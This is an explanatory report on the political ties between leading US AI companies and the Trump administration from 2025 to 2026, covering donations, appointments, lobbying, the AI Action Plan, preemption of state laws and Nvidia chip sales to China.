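# Political ties between leading AI companies and the Trump administration, and their effects on AI regulation, federal funding and public trust

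## What is the alliance between AI companies and the Trump administration, and who belongs to it?

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the largest American AI companies have worked closely with his administration. Their executives have given money, appeared at White House announcements and signed an agreement with the president, and some of their investors have taken government posts. Meanwhile, the administration has cut federal rules on AI, fought state rules and bought the companies' products. People disagree about whether the companies' support greatly influenced those decisions.

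Journalists call the relationship between AI companies and the Trump administration an "alliance", but it has no charter or list of members. In December 2025, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* described Trump's "all-in alliance with tech billionaires and AI companies". Here, "alignment" means the degree to which the companies and the government back each other's aims, rather than the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, which is what AI researchers usually mean by the word. Aims are hard to observe, so the evidence consists mostly of political ties: the donations, appointments, joint announcements, contracts and regular access that link AI companies, their leaders or their investors to the administration. For example, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that Trump answers his text messages at any hour.

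An executive order is a president's binding written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot by itself repeal a state law or create a statute, so preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, depends mainly on Congress. Companies can lobby Congress, and they or their executives can also fund a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Critics of the alliance often allege regulatory capture, in which an agency or government serves the industry it ought to oversee, but this is hard to show.

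### The companies and their investors

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Among American companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic best fit this description. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but they matter more for the chips, computing capacity and capital they supply.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman its president.
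- Google, under Sundar Pichai, develops the Gemini models and rents out computing capacity.
- Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models.
- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.
- Amazon runs a very large cloud business and has invested billions in Anthropic.
- Nvidia designs the chips on which most frontier models run, so it has a particular interest in export controls, the federal rules that require permission before certain technology goes to foreigners.
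- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI development.

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, is the most important of the investors. It has pressed for national rules that would limit state AI laws. Sriram Krishnan and Scott Kupor worked there before they joined the government.

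These companies are not all equally close to Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, while other Silicon Valley companies and investors funded super PACs on the opposite side. Yet Anthropic's Amodei signed the White House accord, the voluntary agreement on AI safety of September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signers as Trump, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. Signing the accord is weak evidence of political sympathy. At the same event, Amodei told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

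### The offices that matter

- The White House AI adviser coordinates policy for the president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held the role in 2025 under the title of AI and crypto czar.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology, and helped to write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of strategy.
- The Department of Commerce administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements with developers to examine their models.
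- The Department of Defense buys AI for the military. It can also designate a company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers security, which restricts the use of its products in defense work.
- The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law.

The people in these posts have changed often. Krishnan, a White House adviser who shaped the Action Plan, planned to leave at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down from the White House*, 2026). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force. Trump named it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its members include Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman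 of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

The officials also disagree with one another. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described rival camps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including government reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael were wary of slowing development or letting new rules reduce competition among frontier developers. Kupor played down the split, saying everyone shared the president's view that "we need to win".

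Susie Wiles played a larger part than her title of White House chief of staff suggests. For eight months she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, and coordinated the departments' work. On November 6, 2026, Trump announced that she would move to another role (Phillips 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). A claim that "the administration" wanted a policy is therefore more informative if it identifies which officials wanted it and whether they still held the same jobs a few months later.

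### Washington before 2025

At the end of 2024, the United States had no federal statute on the development of frontier models. Policy relied on promises from AI companies and an executive order.

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test their products for security, internally and externally, before release, to share information about risks with governments and researchers, and to help users recognize AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed up that September. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing agencies to write safety standards and large agencies to appoint chief AI officers. He also called on developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked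 the order within hours of taking office.

The companies had courted Biden's administration too. Altman, Amodei, Huang, Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all joined an AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024. Altman had even supported a licensing system for advanced models, which goes further than anything in Biden's order. But the US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, industry associations that both count Amazon and Meta as members, strongly criticized the order. Large companies commonly praise an administration while their associations criticize its policies, so it is hard to tell what they really wanted in 2023. An executive who praised Biden's approach and later praised Trump's may have changed his mind, or may simply get along with whoever is in office.

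The parties were divided over AI regulation, but not yet firmly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, attacked a draft of the order as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". But in an AI Policy Institute poll, 64% of Republican voters and 78% of Democrats supported the finished order. States had also started writing their own AI laws. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, and in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. Because they faced the prospect of many different state laws, the companies had a reason to want federal preemption whoever won the election.

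### Two readings of the alliance

The administration and its supporters describe the alliance as a partnership with a national purpose. On the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House calls AI a race for "global dominance" and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. If that is right, it makes sense for a president to spend time with the people who build the models, as a wartime president would with arms makers.

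Supporters also make an economic argument. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, has said that AI will make workers more productive and better paid, and the White House expects new jobs in construction, manufacturing and energy, Axios reported. Supporters say that fixed rules are a poor fit for a fast-moving technology. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. Vice President JD Vance also defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

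Critics on the left and the right say the companies give the administration money and praise in exchange for favors. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that scrutinizes corporate influence on government, argues in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks, who has extensive AI and cryptocurrency investments, steered policy to benefit the industry. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist whose podcast is popular with the president's supporters, calls the arrangement "crony capitalism". He told Axios that Trump was catering to an arrogant elite whose products threaten the jobs of the people who elected him, and predicted that the technology executives would desert the president once the midterm campaign turned ugly.

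### What would tell the readings apart

Both readings predict light regulation and generous contracts, so a list of policies that pleased the industry can't show which is right. Both can also be true of a single decision, since an official may sincerely believe that fewer rules help the United States against China, and may have come to believe it by talking with people who profit from fewer rules. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful for distinguishing the two readings.

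Requests are the easiest to check because companies often put them in writing. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the administration preempt pending state AI laws, and in May House Republicans inserted a ten-year ban on such laws into a tax and spending bill. The close match in content and timing could reflect influence or simply agreement, since many Republicans already disliked AI regulation.

The companies have often received less than announcements implied. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against those laws instead. Szewczyk and Brown (2026), two lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, explain in their review *Inside Year One* that the order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and the commerce secretary to identify laws that conflict with national policy. The state laws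 stayed in force. A contract's ceiling, the most that the government may spend, can also be far above what it does spend.

The hardest thing to establish is what the administration would have done without the companies' support. The Republican platform of July 2024 already promised to repeal Biden's order, so donations aren't needed to explain the repeal. The 2026 accord is voluntary, but that isn't by itself a sign of special favor, because Biden also relied on voluntary commitments. One approach is to compare AI with other industries. Szewczyk and Brown observe that the administration took a deregulatory approach to business in general, and that AI and technology companies gained even more from it than most. They place this extra gain, which the general approach doesn't explain, after a "quick showing of support and influence" by several large technology companies. The order of events fits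 the critics' reading, but it would also fit if the president simply thought AI was more important than other industries.

The administration's treatment of companies that objected helps show whether its favors depend on loyalty. If they do, critics should fare worse than allies with similar products. A government mainly trying to outcompete China should keep its contracts with a capable developer even when the chief executive criticizes it. Anthropic is the obvious test case, but an imperfect one, because its dispute with the government was also about the terms on which the military could use its models.

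PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by June 2026 an industry that had "bet heavily" on Trump was reeling from his administration's plan to vet AI models, and that some in it missed Biden-style regulation. Curi reported that the government had since reviewed top models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the critics' reading, that companies get what they want in return for their support. It is consistent with a looser version, that good relations bring companies a hearing and some protection but no settled policy.

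### Turning points, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 20, 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- February 27, 2026: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.
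- June 2, 2026: Trump signs an order for voluntary government review of frontier models before release.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House accord.
- November 6, 2026: Trump announces that Wiles will leave the post of chief of staff.
- December 3, 2026: Officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

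## What have AI executives and investors given Trump and his administration?

Technology companies and their executives gave over $300 million to Trump's 2024 election effort and to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting him, according to *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats* (Rozen and Alper, 2026). Elon Musk spent over $250 million to help elect Trump and gave MAGA Inc. at least $5 million in 2025, which together make up roughly five-sixths of the total. The largest gift from anyone else who runs a frontier AI developer was $25 million, from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

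Some totals are much higher. Claypool (2026), in *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, counted at least $653 million. Claypool works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that strongly criticizes the industry. His total includes gifts to Republicans in general as well as to Trump, along with inaugural donations, legal settlements and a film deal. Some of the donors have little to do with frontier AI, such as Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's parent company, who gave $116 million with his wife. Musk and his companies account for $361 million, or 55%.

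### The super PAC

An individual may give a federal candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, and a corporation may give nothing. Neither limit applies to gifts to a super PAC, as long as it spends independently of candidates. Super PACs must name their donors in public filings, so gifts to MAGA Inc. are easier to check than most of the others.

| Donor | Connection to AI | Known gifts to MAGA Inc. since January 2025 |
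|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | He is president of OpenAI | $25 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Investors in OpenAI and many start-ups | $12 million |
| Tools for Humanity | Sam Altman co-founded it; a separate company from OpenAI | $5 million |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | $5 million |
| Asha Jadeja | Early investor in Google | $5 million |
| Advanced Micro Devices | Designs AI chips | $1 million |

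MAGA Inc.'s own *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) supports parts of this. It covers the first half of that year and lists the chip company's $1 million and two gifts from Marc Andreessen totaling $3 million. Claypool counted $5 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders combined toward the 2026 elections by April 2026, while Rozen and Alper found $12 million by August. Gifts made between the two counts may explain the difference.

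The AI donors' gifts in the table total $53 million, about 12% of what MAGA Inc. raised from the start of 2025 to November 23, 2026. If we count only the Brockmans, Musk and Altman's company, the share is about 8%. *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a PaidForPolitics page built on federal data, lists $449.4 million raised through October 14, and MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists another $9.9 million through November 23. The committee's biggest donors were Foris Dax, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, and Miriam Adelson, a longtime Republican donor.

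Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025. The Brockmans' gift made up nearly a quarter of that total.

MAGA Inc.'s independence from Trump is disputed. Federal law bars officeholders from controlling groups that raise unlimited money, and Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the Federal Election Commission alleges that Trump controls MAGA Inc. The complaint rests on his own statements. In September 2026 he told reporters that the committee's funds were "my money that I control" and described how he decides which candidates to help. The allegation is unproven, but if Trump described the arrangement accurately, a gift to MAGA Inc. is much closer to a gift to the president than the law intends.

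The filings also don't always show where money originally came from. Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump group that keeps its donors secret, gave the super PAC over $21 million in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). People outside the group can't tell whether any of that money came from AI companies.

### The inauguration and the ballroom

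An inaugural committee can also accept unlimited gifts from companies and individuals. It has to name donors who give $200 or more, but it doesn't have to publish how it spends the money. Trump's second inaugural committee raised about $240 million, more than double the previous record, set by his first. Claypool attributes $35 million of this to technology companies and executives, not counting the cryptocurrency industry. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, as did Altman personally.

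A million dollars is trivial for Google or Nvidia. The gifts show that the companies wanted to start on good terms with the new president, but they are weak evidence of much more. When a reporter asked about the technology executives at the ceremony, Trump replied, "They're not going to get anything from me."

Donations for the ballroom that Trump is building in place of the White House's East Wing are harder to trace. Trump has said that the ballroom will cost $400 million and that private donors will pay for all of it. The donors include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, but most of the amounts are secret. An exception is the $22 million that Google's parent company, Alphabet, contributed to settle Trump's lawsuit over YouTube's suspension of his account after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Meta settled a similar suit and put $22 million toward Trump's future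 presidential library.

These settlement payments differ from ordinary donations because companies often settle lawsuits they expect to win, just to end them. But few plaintiffs also oversee the regulators of the companies they sue, as Trump does. The Brennan Center notes that Meredith O'Rourke, the finance director of Trump's 2024 campaign, leads the fundraising for the ballroom and reportedly tells him who has given. Trump may therefore know more about these gifts than the public does, even though disclosure rules are meant to inform the public.

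### Why the donors say they gave

Altman said in December 2024 that he wanted to help keep America ahead and that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI. Brockman wrote on X a year later that he and his wife wanted to support American innovation and dialogue between the government and the technology industry. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said Trump seemed to have a lot of energy for cutting regulation and added, "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him."

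None of these reasons implies a bargain. People commonly give to politicians who already agree with them, and a chief executive who thinks regulation is bad for the country will usually also think it is bad for his company. The donors' histories reveal a little more about their motives. Before September 2025, Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. That autumn he and his wife gave $25 million each to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI industry donors fund to influence congressional races. A first-time major donor who chooses those two groups is probably thinking more about AI policy than about the Republican Party.

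Musk gave $5 million to Trump's super PAC on June 27, 2025, a few weeks after the two fell out publicly. Days later he again attacked the president's tax and spending bill and promised to support a Republican congressman who had opposed it, according to the Brennan Center. The donation may have been a failed attempt to reconcile, but it shows that giving to Trump's super PAC isn't reliable evidence that the donor and the president are allies.

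### From the industry into office

Four people with backgrounds in the industry held senior roles: David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan, Michael Kratsios and Musk. They differed in their conflicts of interest and their influence over AI policy.

David Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In 2024 he gave $400,000 to super PACs supporting Trump and hosted a fundraiser that raised about $12 million. Trump then made him AI and crypto czar. Sacks served as a special government employee, a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. He did not need Senate confirmation, faced lighter disclosure rules than most senior officials and could stay at his firm.

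Sacks and Craft sold their direct holdings of cryptocurrency before he started, and he said he had sold most of his AI assets too. But Claypool cites a New York Times investigation that found he had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion that he had used the job to benefit himself and his friends. The number of stakes is a poor guide to what he stood to gain, since many could be tiny, and a company that merely uses AI has different interests from one that trains frontier models. The White House also gave him ethics waivers covering crypto and AI. A waiver makes it legal for an official to work on a matter despite a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The law allows one if the person who appoints the official judges that his financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of his work.

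Sacks influenced policy by advising the president and helping to write the AI Action Plan, though he couldn't issue regulations. He consistently argued for a hands-off approach. He left the post in March 2026 but remains an outside adviser to the White House on technology, and he co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Kratsios. Claypool counts just one scientist and nine technology billionaires on the council, including Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The council can't make rules, but it gives company leaders an official channel for advising the president about their own industry.

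Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz until the end of 2024 and had earlier worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. He was the senior White House policy adviser on AI from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. He shaped the Action Plan and, in May 2025, traveled to the Middle East before Trump's visit to encourage governments there to adopt American AI. His former firm had a general interest in both his domestic and foreign work because it owns stakes in many AI companies.

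Kratsios came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers including OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. He had worked in the White House during Trump's first term, so he had more government experience than the others. He directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. That job requires Senate confirmation, and nominees for such jobs must file a public financial disclosure and an ethics agreement. He was still in office in August 2026, when Rozen and Alper reported that Sacks and Krishnan had left.

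Musk oversaw the administration's cuts to the federal workforce until the end of May 2025. He had the most obvious conflict of interest, since SpaceX was a major federal contractor and several agencies regulated his companies. The White House said he would excuse himself if a conflict came up, which left much of the judgment to him. But his government work wasn't mainly about AI rules, so his appointment is weaker evidence about AI policy than those of Sacks and Krishnan.

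Political donations and fundraising may have helped some of these people get their jobs, but they don't clearly explain every appointment. The Brennan Center names several people who gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million and received posts, including Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA. Musk's spending clearly helped make him important to Trump, and Sacks was a useful fundraiser. However, neither Krishnan nor Kratsios appears in Claypool's table of the largest technology donors. A simpler explanation for their appointments is that Trump's circle already included many technology investors, who recommended people they knew and agreed with. Such appointments can tilt policy toward an industry even if no one donated in exchange for a job.

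### Lobbying and public support

Lobbying, unlike donations to one side, targets both parties. Outside lobbying firms took in almost $92 million from work that touched on AI in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). This figure is rough because firms don't have to divide their income by topic, so a filing that mentions both AI and taxes counts in full. The search terms also included "autonomous vehicles" and "big data". The total leaves out the companies' own lobbying staff, on whom the largest companies spend much of their lobbying money. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025, on all subjects.

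The firms court lawmakers from both parties, but they value access to Trump. Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist whose clients include Andreessen Horowitz and IBM, joined technology executives at a televised meeting with the president on December 10, 2025, where the group pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools. Trump signed his order against state AI laws the next day.

Executives have also publicly supported Trump, which requires little from them but may be very valuable to a president who wants credit for investment and jobs. The day after the inauguration, Altman stood with Trump, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers that has since run into disagreements and delays. At a White House dinner that September, Brin thanked the administration for "supporting our companies instead of fighting with them." In March 2026,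 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined Trump to sign a voluntary pledge to pay for their data centers' electricity.

Amazon's deal with Melania Trump is harder to classify. The company agreed to pay $40 million to license a documentary about her, nearly triple the next-highest offer, and the Wall Street Journal reported that over 70% of the fee would go to her. Amazon has said it bought the film because it expected customers to love it. By early March 2026 the film had earned $16.6 million worldwide, not counting its value to Amazon's streaming service. The price looks high for a purely commercial decision, but studios often overpay for films.

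### Did the companies court Biden in the same way?

One defense of the companies is that they court every administration, and Trump seems to agree. He said the executives at his inauguration had all been with Biden, and "Now they're all with me."

The defense is right that AI companies also lobbied and had access under Biden. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Company leaders sat on Biden's AI safety board and his science council. The council included Lisa Su, who runs Advanced Micro Devices, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, although most of its members were scientists and engineers. AI investors also gave to both sides in 2024. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump and later the same amount to one supporting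 Kamala Harris. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, gave tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats.

Donors have given far more to support Trump as a sitting president than they gave to support Biden. The Brennan Center found that groups supporting Biden raised $57 million in the year after his election, while the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. had raised $305 million by early 2026. The gap is more striking because donors expected Biden to run again, while the Constitution bars Trump from another term. Biden's inaugural fund raised about $62 million, roughly a quarter of what Trump's did, though the pandemic had shrunk the event. Google gave to both funds, but gave about three times as much to Trump's.

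Biden also had no equivalent of Sacks, an active investor who coordinated AI policy while keeping his place at his firm. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, was an academic. Arati Prabhakar, who directed Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been a venture capitalist but had left that work about a decade earlier.

AI leaders would probably have given more in 2025 than in 2021 to any president, because their industry was far richer and Washington had far more decisions to make about it. Other industries also gave heavily. Foris Dax gave MAGA Inc. $35 million, as much as the Brockmans, Musk, and Altman's company combined. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) lists donors in crypto, tobacco and health care who received favorable decisions soon after giving. The tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million, its executives met Trump two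 days later, and within a week the government allowed it to sell fruit-flavored vapes. Crosby and Sims point out that correlation isn't causation, but a run of such cases makes coincidence less likely.

The timing of the largest AI gift is less suspicious. The Brockmans gave their $25 million in September 2025, about three months before Trump signed the order against state AI laws. But before the gift, House Republicans had already tried to ban those laws, and the administration had published an Action Plan that the industry liked. The gift might have been a reward or a way to keep a friendly policy in place, but it came too late to have created that policy.

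## Which federal AI rules changed, and had the companies asked for it?

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. Many in the industry were pleased, but he hadn't needed them to suggest it. He had promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed it, when few technology executives supported him. The companies had more to do with some of the later changes, especially the decisions to let Nvidia sell chips to China.

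### What Biden's order required

Biden's order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Probably no model had reached that threshold when he signed the order. The companies had to explain how they would protect the model from theft and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, because officials worried about biological weapons. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

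The order gave the government no power to block a model's release, and its reporting duty had barely taken effect when Trump removed it. The Commerce Department began asking developers for information in early 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finished it.

Three days after repealing Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance. Officials had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The new memos, issued in April 2025, kept some of Biden's system, including the chief AI officers and extra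 safeguards for high-impact uses.

Order 14179 put no new duties on frontier developers. They still had to obey export controls and general laws, such as consumer protection and copyright law, but they no longer had to report their training plans or test results to the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, and those agreements survived the repeal.

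### What the AI Action Plan directed

The White House published its AI plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. It lists more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan isn't a law, and many of its items are only recommendations to agencies. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of it. They cover permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and political neutrality in the models that agencies buy.

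Much of the plan is deregulatory. It recommended asking businesses which federal rules hold back AI, and reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations that began under Biden. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

Other parts of the plan could have come from Biden's administration. The plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed federal testing institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also called for research into how models work internally, screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, and ways to verify the location of advanced chips to make them harder to smuggle to China. Nvidia has resisted location requirements, so the plan didn't simply follow the industry's wishes.

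### Requests and results

More than 10,000 people and organizations sent comments to the White House on what the plan should contain. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz sent theirs in March 2025. The five companies agreed on some subjects and disagreed on others.

OpenAI proposed that developers work with the government voluntarily and receive protection from state laws in return. It also asked the government to preserve developers' ability to train AI on copyrighted material under fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses of a work without its owner's permission. It argued that the United States would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't. Google made similar requests about state laws and copyright. Meta wanted the administration to declare that training on publicly available data is fair use, and it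 defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz also defended open models, and argued that the federal government should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

Anthropic's submission differed from the others. The company asked for stronger government testing, tighter controls on chips, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, but it didn't ask the government to override state laws or settle the copyright question.

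| Request in March 2025 | Main supporters | What the plan and later decisions delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | An order against state laws in December 2025, but no federal statute | Partly granted |
| Protect training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Supportive statements, but no new legal protection | Partly granted |
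| Ease the worldwide limits on chip exports | Google | No enforcement from May 2025, then new limits on five countries in November 2026 | Partly granted |
| Keep three tiers of countries for chip exports, with more in the top tier | OpenAI | The administration abandoned the tiers | Refused |
| Restrict Nvidia's H20 chip and lower some countries' chip allowances | Anthropic | H20 sales stopped for three months, then resumed; the allowances never took effect | Refused |
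| Leave open models unrestricted | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | The plan encouraged open models | Granted |
| Speed up permits for data centers and power | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | An order in July 2025 | Granted |
| Keep a federal body that tests models for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | The plan gave this work to the renamed institute | Granted |

The administration gave AI companies only limited help on copyright. When Trump launched the plan, he said that AI developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article a model learns from, but the plan didn't mention copyright. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it considered training on copyrighted work legal but wanted the courts to decide. Companies still had to defend themselves against lawsuits from authors, publishers and artists. Anthropic had already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a case about pirated books.

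*Big Tech gets what it wants*, a New York Times article that ran in The Star, said that by January 2026 the biggest technology companies were "reaping almost everything they wanted". That fairly described the wider industry, which had also gained from the administration's cryptocurrency policy, but it fits the five submissions less well. Three of the eight requests in the table succeeded fully, and Republicans generally support faster permits even without a request from Google.

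Requests that conflicted with one another are more informative, because the administration had to disappoint somebody. Most of those were about chips.

### The AI diffusion rule

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the rest of the world with the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries could import only a limited number, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model.

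Nvidia attacked the rule immediately, and Google complained that it burdened American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and reduce the number of chips that countries in the middle tier could buy without a license.

The administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. This was close to what Nvidia had asked for. Foreign governments had also protested the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump was also about to visit the Persian Gulf, where governments wanted to buy huge numbers of American chips. The formal repeal took another 18 months, and until then exporters couldn't be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

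### The reversals on selling chips to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, making it just weak enough to comply with Biden's export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell it there, which stopped sales. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

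Three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Huang had just met Trump at the White House, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Both the meeting and the trade deal may have played a part, since Huang could have persuaded Trump that the H20 was a minor concession.

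In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Lawyers questioned whether the deal was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licenses. There was soon little revenue to share, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

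Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The government's share rose to 25%. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect this share as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This was probably to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes, which doesn't cover import tariffs.

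The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the license applications. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that the head of BIS, political appointee Jeffrey Kessler, pressured staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Their account doesn't show that Nvidia asked him to intervene, since he could have been carrying out a decision that Trump had announced publicly.

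Nvidia's H200 sales needed China's approval as well as America's. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

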